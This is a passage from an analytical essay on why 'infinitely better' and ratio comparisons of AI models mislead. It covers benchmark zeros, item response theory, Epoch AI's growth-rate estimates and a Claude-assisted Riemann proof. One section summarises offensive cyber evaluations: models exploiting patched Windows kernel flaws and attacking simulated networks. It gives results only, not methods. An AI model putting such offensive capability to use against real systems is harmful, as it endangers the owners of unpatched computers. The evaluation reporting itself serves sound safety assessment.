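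These results support the order of the problems and the models, but rank correlations ignore distances, so they can't show that 40 bits is twice 20. The zero also depends on the reference machine. If one machine continues a sequence correctly without a prompt, it needs zero bits, but another might need several. In the theory behind the test, changing the machine can change the bit count by up to a fixed amount. Adding 10 bits to abilities of 20 and 40 would change their ratio from 2 to 1.67, just as moving the zero of a temperature scale changes the ratio between two temperatures. Nobody can search every possible prompt, so the lowest bit count found may overstate a problem's difficulty.

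### A zero at ignorance

Choi (2026), in *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth*, starts from the formulas of item response theory and fixes their zero at "ignorance", the level at which a person would fail every task in a chosen domain. One version also fixes 1 at mastery of the whole domain. Another has no upper limit, and Choi classifies it as a ratio scale. Its formula for the chance of success, with discrimination a and difficulty b, simplifies to

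P = (exp(aθ) − 1)/(exp(aθ) + exp(ab))

When ability θ is zero, P is zero on every problem. In ordinary item response theory, ability would have to be minus infinity for that to happen.

However, a shared zero doesn't settle what "twice as able" means. If every problem has a discrimination of 1, the odds of success are

P/(1 − P) = (exp(θ) − 1)/(exp(b) + 1)

so exp(θ) − 1 is a strength of the kind that Rasch's theory uses. A model with θ = 2 has twice the ability of one with θ = 1, but 3.7 times its strength. Both scales put zero at the same place and make the same predictions for every problem, yet they disagree about the multiple.

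Setting zero at a level a model can actually have, such as ignorance of a domain, also brings back the division by zero. A model at that level has zero ability, so any model above it would be "infinitely" more able within that domain. Adding easier tasks to the domain could lift the same model above zero.

In three simulations, Choi found that the version with a fixed mastery level measured no better than ordinary item response theory. Its advantages were in interpretation and speed of calculation. Choi used the unlimited version only to describe growth over time and did not test it as a measure of ability. In practice, the zero also depended on the people whose results were used to set the scale. When Choi reanalysed results from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, people with perfect scores came out at 67%, 75% or 100% of mastery, depending on the estimation method.

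## When "can" against "cannot" is the right comparison

Even without a measure of ability, "infinitely better" can have a weaker meaning, that model C solves a problem no amount of model A would solve. For some problems, this claim is true and important.

### No quantity of the weaker model

Let P_A(n) be the chance that A solves a given problem with n units of some resource, such as attempts, hours or dollars. Let t be the chance of success that the user needs. No quantity of A can replace C on that problem if

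P_C(n) ≥ t for some n, and P_A(n) < t for every n

In practice n needs an upper limit, such as the most that anyone would spend.

John Stuart Mill made a similar claim about value in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He argued that people who know two pleasures may rank one so far above the other that they would not give it up for any quantity of the lesser one. Pleasures ranked this way can't be added up like ordinary numbers. If the lesser pleasure is worth 1 and the higher one 1,000, then 1,001 of the lesser ones are worth more. Any positive number, added to itself enough times, exceeds any other number, which mathematicians call the Archimedean property.

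James Griffin's *Well-Being* (1986) distinguishes "trumping", in which any amount of one good outranks any amount of another, from "discontinuity", in which only a large enough amount does. Trumping can occur when model A's success rate is exactly zero, because a single attempt by model B with a 5% chance of success then beats any number of attempts by A. Discontinuity can occur when all of A's attempts rely on the same idea, which has a 20% chance of being right. More attempts never raise A's chance of success above 20%. One attempt by B is less likely to succeed than that, but 59 independent attempts by B have a 95% chance of success, which A can never reach.

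A common objection to such claims about value uses a long series of goods, each slightly worse than the one before. If no quantity of the last good can match the first, then somewhere in the series there must be a good that no quantity of the next, slightly worse one can match. Models form a series too, because developers save many versions during training. If an early version could never solve a problem and a late one can, then somewhere between them a version that can solve it must directly follow one that cannot. This is less strange for models than for pleasures, since the success rate may only rise from zero to one in a billion between those two versions. The improvement that users notice comes later and may be gradual.

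### When only the first success counts

In some tasks, only the first success has value. Once someone has proved a theorem, a second copy of the proof adds nothing. If the first success is worth V, then n attempts are worth V times the chance that at least one succeeds.

Suppose model A can never solve a problem, model B solves it in 5% of attempts, and model C in 60%. With 100 independent attempts each, B has a 99.4% chance of solving it and C almost exactly 100%, so B and C are nearly equally useful for this problem and A is useless. Dividing by A's score of zero hides the difference between B and C, but that difference hardly matters here, except that B needs 20 attempts on average and C fewer than two.

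The situation can also limit the number of attempts. If a system locks intruders out after ten failures, a model that succeeds on 0.1% of attempts has about a 1% chance of getting in, no matter how much its user is willing to spend.

Partial success may also be worth nothing. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's models on 21 flaws that Microsoft had already fixed in the core of Windows. Attackers can still use such flaws against computers without the fix. Each model had three runs per flaw and had to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the computer.

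| Model | Flaws it used to crash Windows | Flaws it used to take full control |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 18 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 0 |

In several runs, Opus 4.8 found ways to read and write any part of memory and to work out where Windows kept its code, but it could not combine them into an attack. An attacker who needs full control gains nothing from the separate parts, so the zero in the last column is a better measure of the difference between the models for that attacker than the ratio of 18 to 15.

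### Help from people and software

The same test also shows how hard it is to establish that a model "cannot" do something. Opus 4.8 failed all 63 of its runs, but its average success rate on flaws of this kind could still be as high as about 5% to 13%, depending on how similar repeated runs on the same flaw are. Xiao and colleagues write that models could probably have produced such exploits "for a while", given enough time and a good enough harness. In their view, the main changes are the number of exploits and the speed of producing them, which are differences of degree.

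A person might also have joined the parts that Opus 4.8 found. Whether that counts as the model succeeding depends on the question. Someone estimating the danger from skilled attackers should compare how the same attacker does with Opus 4.8, with Mythos Preview, and with neither. If the attacker succeeds in all three cases, neither model was necessary, though both may have saved time. Someone estimating the danger from beginners needs the same comparison with beginners, who may not recognize that the parts fit together.

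Dividing a task into smaller pieces raises the same problem. If an expert chooses the pieces, the expert may have done the hardest part, so anyone who claims that no quantity of A would succeed has to specify what help A may have.

### When each model solves something the other misses

Two models' solved sets are nested if one model solves every problem the other solves. If A solves problems 1, 2 and 3 and C solves 2, 3, 4 and 5, the sets are not nested. Only A solves problem 1, and only C solves 4 and 5, so on the weaker reading each model is infinitely better than the other.

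Scores alone rarely show whether one model solved everything another did. Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 18 of the 21 flaws and Sonnet 4.6 with 13. Up to three of Sonnet 4.6's 13 could be flaws that Mythos Preview missed, so both models must have succeeded with at least 10 of the same flaws.

If model A scores zero on a test, the test can't show whether A solves some problems that model C cannot. A's set of solved problems is empty, and the empty set is a subset of every set, so C seems to do everything A can and more, whatever A could do on other problems. Adding a few problems that suit A might show that neither model can fully replace the other.

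Even with nested sets, one success shows that a model can solve a problem but not how reliably. Xiao and colleagues also gave three models 50 runs at each of 18 flaws in Firefox, asking only for a crash that proved the model had found the flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded in all 50 runs on seven of the flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so on one. In an earlier round with three runs per flaw, Mythos Preview had crashed Firefox at least once with 14 flaws and Opus 4.8 with 11. The two were fairly close in what they could do at least once, but Mythos Preview was much more consistent.

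The right comparison depends on the user. An attacker may need only one working exploit, while a company that wants a model to check every update needs it to succeed nearly every time. Even 50 successes in 50 attempts are compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%, by the same calculation that gives the upper bound on the success rate after 50 failures.

### Two simulated attacks

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes a more realistic case. Outside testers ran an early version of the model on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for practising attacks. Each range has a goal, such as stealing data or disrupting equipment, and the attacker has to link several exploits across different machines to reach it.

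Mythos Preview completed an attack on a simulated company network, which no leading model had done before. The attack would take an expert an estimated ten hours or more. The result suggests that the model could attack a small, poorly protected company without human help. A model that stops one machine short of the data it is trying to steal does not pose the same threat, so "can" against "cannot" is a useful comparison here. However, the simulated company had weak security and no defenders responding.

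The testers also used a range that simulates operational technology, the systems that run industrial equipment, and Mythos Preview did not complete it. No earlier model had completed any of these ranges, so Mythos Preview tied with its predecessors at zero on this one. Anthropic treats this failure as a limit on the size of the improvement. Someone could call the model infinitely better than its predecessors by looking only at the company network, or find no improvement by looking only at the industrial range.

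Neither score of zero proves that the model could not have succeeded. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process and produce, so the testers regard its results as a lower bound. A higher limit might have let it finish the industrial range, or let an earlier model finish the company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the company network, but that is little evidence of how close earlier models came.

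In a separate test, the outside testers asked models to rediscover five insights from unpublished machine learning research. Mythos Preview found four and Claude Opus 4.6 found two. Neither completed the whole task, so recording only whether each model "can" or "cannot" do it would have shown a tie at zero. The testers still called Mythos Preview a significant improvement, partly because it tested hypotheses and fixed its own errors.

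### The Riemann hypothesis

Proving a famous conjecture seems to be the ideal case for comparing "can" with "cannot". The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. These zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on one line, so a proof has to cover every one.

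Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes a failed attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis that summer. An employee who was not a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at it. Claude tried 650 ideas without success. When the employee asked it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 other copies of itself. It still didn't prove the hypothesis, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line, up from the previous record of 41.6%.

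The new record did not mean that Claude was two thirds of the way to a proof. Howlett explains in *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math* that even a result of 100% would not prove the hypothesis, because a tiny share of the infinitely many zeros could still lie elsewhere. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told Howlett that there was "no pathway" from these approaches to the hypothesis itself, and Anthropic did not expect one either. The percentage is therefore not a useful measure of progress towards a proof.

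Three months later, on November 20, Anthropic's mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the proof is correct. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* reports that a separate check of all 175,187 files found no errors.

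In August, one version of Claude, given encouragement but no mathematical guidance, did not find a proof in two sessions. That doesn't rule out that this version could have contributed to one. By November, Claude had a mathematician's guidance, much more time, and new work by others to build on. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Alpöge's timeline begins with a result OpenAI announced on October 6. The model may also have improved, but we can't tell from these two attempts how much that contributed.

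| Who attempts the proof | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude, encouraged by a non-mathematician, in August | No proof |
| Alpöge and Claude, in October and November | Proof |
| Alpöge and an older model, with the same time and published results | Unknown |
| The later Claude without a mathematician | Unknown |
| Alpöge without AI | Unknown |

To credit the newer model with the whole difference, we would need to know that Alpöge would have failed with an older one.

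In an account quoted by Mowshowitz, Alpöge describes important roles for both partners. Alpöge had been trying to combine two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and steered the work towards a similar situation in the real problem. Claude then supplied technical ideas that astonished Alpöge and, in Alpöge's words, "far outpaced me near the finish line".

Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* that the proof needed extensive human guidance and that current AI could not have found it alone. Alpöge's account supports the claim that the guidance mattered. But we can't conclude from one successful collaboration that Claude would have failed without it, or from one failure in August that Claude was incapable of success.

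Human guidance can also make a model look more independent than it was. When Anthropic investigated early reports that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself, it found that in some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In Alpöge's account, Claude did more than that and contributed several central ideas.

Expert opinion was a poor guide to what AI could not do. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050 (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Skilled forecasters gave a 10% chance that, by the end of 2026, anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, a list of famous problems with million-dollar prizes. According to Mowshowitz, Claude put the chance of a proof within a 40-day period at 0.05%.

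The proof may not have required AI either. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a draft proof of more than 900 pages without AI. It is unfinished and has known problems, but if Masullo or others can repair it, people could eventually have solved the problem without AI. The success is also weak evidence of how well AI does other kinds of work. Williams suggests that models able to solve the hardest mathematical problems may still struggle to plan a wedding.

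### Work that nobody would have done without AI

The same problem arises when researchers measure how much time AI saves. They usually divide the time a task would have taken without AI by the time it took with AI. If nobody would have done the task without AI, there is no baseline time, so the speed-up is undefined.

Surveys can separately count the work people would not have done without AI. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025) surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, who estimated that such work made up 27% of what they did with Claude. This figure measures how common the extra work is, but not how much it is worth.

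Suppose a programmer works 40 hours with AI. In 30 of those hours, the programmer finishes tasks that would have taken 45 hours without it. The other 10 hours go to extra tasks that would have taken 100 hours by hand, and the programmer would never have spent that long on them.

| Treatment of the extra tasks | Calculation | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 45/30 | 1.5 |
| Count the 100 hours they would have taken | 145/40 | 3.6 |
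| Count zero hours, since the programmer would not have done them | 45/40 | 1.1 |

Counting the tasks as zero hours makes AI look less useful because the programmer did more with it. Counting them as 100 hours exaggerates the benefit, because the programmer did not think they were worth that much time. But the programmer chose to spend 10 hours on them, so they are presumably worth between 10 and 100 hours. The value of the programmer's work was therefore between 1.4 and 3.6 times that of 40 hours without AI.

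Economists have a similar problem with new goods, whose sales rise from zero. In *The Valuation of the Social Income* (1940), John Hicks proposed treating a new good as if it had already been on sale at a price just high enough that nobody bought it. Economists call this the reservation price. For a single buyer, it is the most they would pay.

Suppose a security company would pay up to $20,000 for a working Windows exploit to test its defences. In the test by Xiao and colleagues, Mythos Preview's exploits cost about $2,000 each, so the company would gain $18,000 from the first one, even if Opus 4.8 could never produce an exploit at any price. The benefit of switching to the stronger model would therefore be finite even though the weaker model's cost per success would be infinite.

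With many buyers or many tasks, the gain is the area under the demand curve and above the actual price. If AI lets a group of workers do a certain kind of task in 10 hours, they might do five such tasks. Suppose demand falls in a straight line and reaches zero at 60 hours per task. The gain is then

½ × 5 × (60 − 10) = 125 hours

The number of tasks rises from zero to five, which has no percentage increase, but the gain is a definite number.

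But nobody has observed how many tasks the workers would do if each took more than 10 hours. If the number were 500/p², where p is the hours per task, they would still do five at 10 hours each. Demand would never reach zero, so the reservation price would be infinite, but the gain would be only 50 hours, less than half the gain with the straight line.

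## Comparing one model generation with the next

Premise 4 takes a ratio from one test and applies it to capability in general. People are most likely to do this when a new model has just solved problems that the previous generation could not. But a single test would show gains of very different sizes even if every generation improved by the same amount.

### Steady progress on a fixed test

Suppose all the problems on a test are equally difficult and the first model solves about one in 1,100. If the log-odds of solving a problem rise by one unit with each generation, the odds multiply by about 2.7 each time.

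| Generation | Score | Difference from the previous generation | Ratio to the previous generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09% | | |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.2 points | 2.7 |
| 3 | 0.7% | 0.4 points | 2.7 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 1.1 points | 2.7 |
| 5 | 4.7% | 2.9 points | 2.6 |
| 6 | 12% | 7.2 points | 2.5 |
| 7 | 27% | 15 points | 2.3 |
| 8 | 50% | 23 points | 1.9 |
| 9 | 73% | 23 points | 1.5 |
| 10 | 88% | 15 points | 1.2 |
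| 11 | 95% | 7.2 points | 1.1 |

The differences suggest that progress was negligible at first, surged around generation 8 and then slowed down, while the ratios suggest that it was rapid until about generation 6 and has been slowing ever since. The models improved at a constant pace on the log-odds scale, but the same eleven scores could show progress speeding up or slowing down on another scale of ability.

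Now suppose the test has 250 problems. Solving one gives a score of 0.4%, so assume for simplicity that the testers record any lower success rate as zero. Generations 1 and 2 score zero and generation 3 doesn't, so generation 3 looks infinitely better than generation 2, even though that step was the same size as the others. With 25 problems, the lowest score above zero would be 4%, and the "infinite" step would come between generations 4 and 5. With 2,500 problems, there would be no such step.

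### The records on ARC-AGI-3

The real records on ARC-AGI-3 rose almost as far in eight months. The leading models all scored under 1% when the benchmark came out in March 2026, and the best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, had 0.5% on the April list. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) announced a record of 1.5% on June 1. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, the record had reached 7.8% before Claude Opus 5 raised it to 30.2% in July. ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra 62.7% in September. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports the latest figure, 79% in November. All these scores come from the standard harness.

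| Model | Score | Score difference | Score ratio | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 1.0 points | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 6.3 points | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 22.4 points | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 32.5 points | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 16.3 points | 1.3 | 0.8 |

As in the invented example, the differences peak near the middle of the scale and the ratios fall towards 1. GPT-5.6 Sol made the largest advance by ratio, and GPT-6 Astra the largest by difference. The first four steps are closer in size when measured in log-odds, but this is only a rough guide because an ARC-AGI-3 score also depends on how many moves a model needs.

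The record rose by 3.3 log-odds units in the eight weeks after June 1, then by 1.4 over the next six weeks and by 0.8 over about the next ten. Progress appears to have slowed, but the later scores may mostly measure how well models handle the standard harness, since GPT-6 Astra had already scored 99.9% in September with OpenAI's memory features.

The sizes of the steps also depend on which models we compare. ddxgz's blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* cites a score of 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic's successive Opus models scored 0.5%, 0.18%, 1.5% and 30.2%. Opus 4.8 scored about 8 times as high as Opus 4.7, and Opus 5 scored about 20 times as high as Opus 4.8.

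### Training for one kind of problem

ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning, but The Decoder suggests that a change in training may explain part of it. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the benchmark and its format were public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles. Anthropic has not explained the gain, and there is no evidence that it trained the model on the actual games.

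A single test can't show whether a model has gained general ability or skill at one kind of problem. Suppose a model's log-odds on a test depend on θ + s, where θ is its general ability and s is any extra skill at that kind of problem. The test measures only the sum. Log-odds rose by 3.3 from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, which could mean a gain of 3.3 in general ability, or a gain of 1 in general ability and 2.3 in skill at puzzle games.

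A second test that nobody trained for would help separate general ability from the extra skill. If log-odds on that test rose by only 1, and both tests were equally sensitive to general ability, we could attribute the other 2.3 units of the rise on the first test to the extra skill. But if the second test also used puzzle games, some of the extra skill would carry over and make general ability look higher than it was.

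Guanghan Ning's private benchmark Witness, also made up of interactive puzzle games, comes close to such a test. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and was statistically tied with Claude Fable 5 and another developer's model, Kimi K3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on puzzles of the same genre.

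Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the weak result on one unusual game could be an isolated regression. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall. One game is weak evidence. The results on Witness as a whole are more informative, and Ning later clarified that they show a broader gain, though a much smaller one than on ARC-AGI-3.

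A low score is no better as a measure of general capability. GPT-5.6 Sol's results on ARC-AGI-3 puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem. If we compared it with Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 alone, we would conclude that Opus 5 was four times better, but we wouldn't know which model was better at mathematics.

By December, a score in the seventies no longer required one of the leading models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built around Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-source model compressed to run on limited hardware. Its agents test guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of moves and save what they learn in files. The system scored 75.56 on the ARC-AGI-3 competition's public leaderboard, running for nine hours on a single graphics card. This score isn't directly comparable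 with Fable 5.2's 79%, because the software was built for the benchmark and the conditions were different. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary design and training choices, so the underlying model's general ability may account for little of the rise from under 1%.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-5

Comparing models on several tests makes the result depend less on any one of them. Epoch AI used several tests to compare the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. It could not use the same tests for both steps because, before GPT-5 was released, models had already come close to full marks on most tests where GPT-3 had a meaningful score. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, had reached 99% on the programming benchmark HumanEval.

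Epoch AI therefore chose widely cited tests from each period, especially ones on which the earlier model had struggled. It found dramatic gains in both periods, which it reported in percentage points for simplicity. It acknowledged that going from 90% to 95% is arguably harder and more significant than going from 50% to 55%. If it had used score ratios instead, the tests with the lowest starting scores would have dominated the comparison.

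Choosing tests that the earlier model found hard leaves plenty of room for a gain in percentage points. Suppose every major version raises the score by four log-odds units. If the earlier version scores 12% on a test, the next scores 88%, a gain of 76 points. If the earlier version scores 50%, the same improvement adds only 48 points.

The choice also makes it hard to tell which of two large steps was larger, though Epoch AI's method is still good evidence that both were large. If one version added eight units instead of four, it would go from 12% to 99.8%, a gain of 88 points. Doubling the real improvement would add only 12 points to the measured one.

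Epoch AI also couldn't find scores for the original March 2023 version of GPT-4 on three of the tests, so it used a June 2023 version for two and an April 2024 version for the third. The later versions had probably improved, so Epoch AI treats the gains it calculated as a loose lower bound.

Time horizons allow a comparison on a single measure. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4's horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. The table adds release dates and horizons from Epoch AI's data.

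| Step | Change in horizon | Ratio | Difference | Time between releases | Time per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 9 seconds to 5.4 minutes | 36 | 5.2 minutes | 33.5 months | 6.5 months |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 5.4 minutes to 2.3 hours | 25 | 2.2 hours | 28.8 months | 6.2 months |

The later step was smaller than the earlier one when measured as a ratio, but about 25 times larger when measured as a difference. It also took nearly five months less, so each doubling took slightly less time on average.

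The two multiples may not actually differ. GPT-4's horizon is the numerator of one and the denominator of the other, so any error in it raises one multiple and lowers the other. If GPT-4's true horizon were 4.5 minutes, which is within its 95% interval of 2.5 to 9.7 minutes, both multiples would be about 30.

### How new tests bring back the zero

Each time designers replace a nearly solved test with a harder one, the previous generation scores near zero again. In the invented example, generations 9 and 10 score 73% and 88%, a ratio of 1.2. If designers then release a test seven log-odds units harder, again with 250 problems, generation 9's success rate falls to 0.25%, which the testers record as zero, and generation 10's falls to 0.7%. Generation 10 now looks infinitely better than generation 9, although neither model has changed.

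The same thing happens with a real pair of models on tests of different difficulty. The table uses Epoch AI's 2025 data for GPT-5 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Score difference | Score ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49% | 85% | 36 points | 1.7 |
| SimpleBench (common sense) | 18% | 57% | 39 points | 3.2 |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 0% | 25% | 25 points | undefined |

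FrontierMath has the smallest difference and the "infinite" ratio. A year after GPT-5, the benchmark had little room left even in tier 4, its hardest section. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on tier 4 in early 2026, and Claude Fable 5 scored 88%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* then reported 98%. Comparing GPT-6 Astra with its successor on mathematics will require harder problems, and GPT-6 Astra may well score close to zero on them.

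Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's comment that scores on the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark took four years to go from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7% in December 2024. The slow rise from 0% to 5% has an undefined ratio, which people would call infinite, whereas the step to o3, which Chollet called "surprising and important", was a factor of about 15.

The released version of o3 scored only 3.0% at its medium setting on ARC-AGI-2, the successor to ARC-AGI-1, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. By July 2026, Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, but 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize is now considering what the next benchmark should test, including open-ended innovation, so the pattern of low early scores followed by higher ones may well repeat.

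Running older models on the new test doesn't help much if they all score zero. Indexes that combine many benchmarks rely instead on models that score well above zero on both the old and the new test.

### Comparing rates of growth

On an interval scale of ability, it is meaningful to say that one model is improving twice as fast as another, but not that it is twice as able. A rate of improvement is a difference in ability divided by the time it took, so the ratio of two rates doesn't depend on the scale's zero point or the size of its units.

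Epoch AI estimated that the best score on its Capabilities Index rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.85. If we changed the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0 and GPT-5 scored 100, the rates would become 42 and 77 points a year, but their ratio would still be 1.85.

Epoch AI found the change in four steps.

1. It estimated index values for 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025.
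2. It kept the 17 that had set a new record.
3. It tried 5,000 possible break dates. For each, it fitted two straight lines that met at that date.
4. It chose the date on which the lines came closest to the records, April 8, 2024.

Two lines will always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI also used two criteria that penalize the extra flexibility. Both favoured two lines. Across 2,000 random resamples of the records, one criterion favoured two lines 90% of the time and the other about 80%. A speed-up is therefore likely, but its size is uncertain. The 90% interval for the ratio of the later growth rate to the earlier one runs from 1.3 to 3.1.

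This ratio can also have a zero denominator. If the record had not improved before April 2024, later progress would have been "infinitely" faster.

### Objections about break dates

The date of the change is even less certain than its size. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of March 2023 to August 2024. It notes that the speed-up roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview, in September 2024, after the interval ends, and the fit alone can't show what caused the change.

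The acceleration may have been gradual. Suppose growth rose steadily from 6 points a year to 18 over four years. It would average 9 points a year in the first half and 15 in the second, a ratio of 1.7, without any sudden change in the middle. Epoch AI compared its two lines with a single straight line but left the comparison with smooth exponential growth for later work.

METR's time horizons, a different measure, offer some support. Epoch AI found a 40% speed-up in them, with a break in October 2024. The index also sped up in roughly the same year, but by about twice as much.

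Anthropic used a similar method to judge whether Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of the company's earlier trend. It built its own version of Epoch AI's index, drew one line through its record-setting models before a chosen break and another through those after it, and divided the second slope by the first. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which of three models released before Mythos Preview it used as the break.

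One large jump can produce such a range. Suppose a company releases a model every six months, and the models' abilities are 100, 105, 110, 115, 120 and 133. The table compares average growth before and after each of three possible breaks.

| Model at the break | Growth before | Growth after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third (110) | 10 points a year | 15.3 points a year | 1.5 |
| Fourth (115) | 10 points a year | 18 points a year | 1.8 |
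| Fifth (120) | 10 points a year | 26 points a year | 2.6 |

Only the last model departs from the trend. A later break gives that model more weight in the second slope. With the latest possible break, the slope depends on it entirely, so an error in its score directly changes the ratio. Anthropic says the error bars for Mythos Preview are quite large and that it doesn't know whether the faster growth will continue.

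Even a reliable ratio wouldn't explain the faster growth. Anthropic concluded that AI had not sped up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Its most direct evidence is interviews with the people behind the advances, who said they had made them without significant help from AI, though Anthropic can't publish the details. Its staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the overall rate of progress, partly because research also needs computing power.

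### Objections about linking tests

Models from different periods seldom take the same tests, so a growth rate also depends on how accurately researchers have linked the tests. If the link makes newer tests look five index points harder than they are, models that took only those tests would be rated five points too high. Epoch AI's estimates imply about 25 points of growth between April 2024 and the last record, in November 2025. If five of those points came from a faulty link, the true growth would be 20 points, and the ratio would fall from 1.85 to about 1.5.

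Epoch AI's links are weakest for the oldest models. To include models from before 2023, it relaxed its usual rules to accept those with as few as three scores. It reports that leaving these models out doesn't substantially change its conclusions, so they are less likely to explain the speed-up.

Anthropic's index combines public scores with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Only a few models and tests connect the two groups, so Anthropic warns against comparing its values directly with Epoch AI's. Few of the benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely. Anthropic found the slope ratio relatively stable when it left out families of benchmarks or groups of models, but it still considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty. A different reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

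Finally, a ratio of growth rates is meaningful only if equal distances on the scale represent equal gains in ability. Lewis disputes that this is true of Epoch AI's index. Time horizons show how much the choice of scale matters. For the same models and release dates, the horizon grew about 29 times as fast between GPT-4 and GPT-5 as between GPT-3 and GPT-4 when measured in minutes, but only 1.05 times as fast when measured in doublings.
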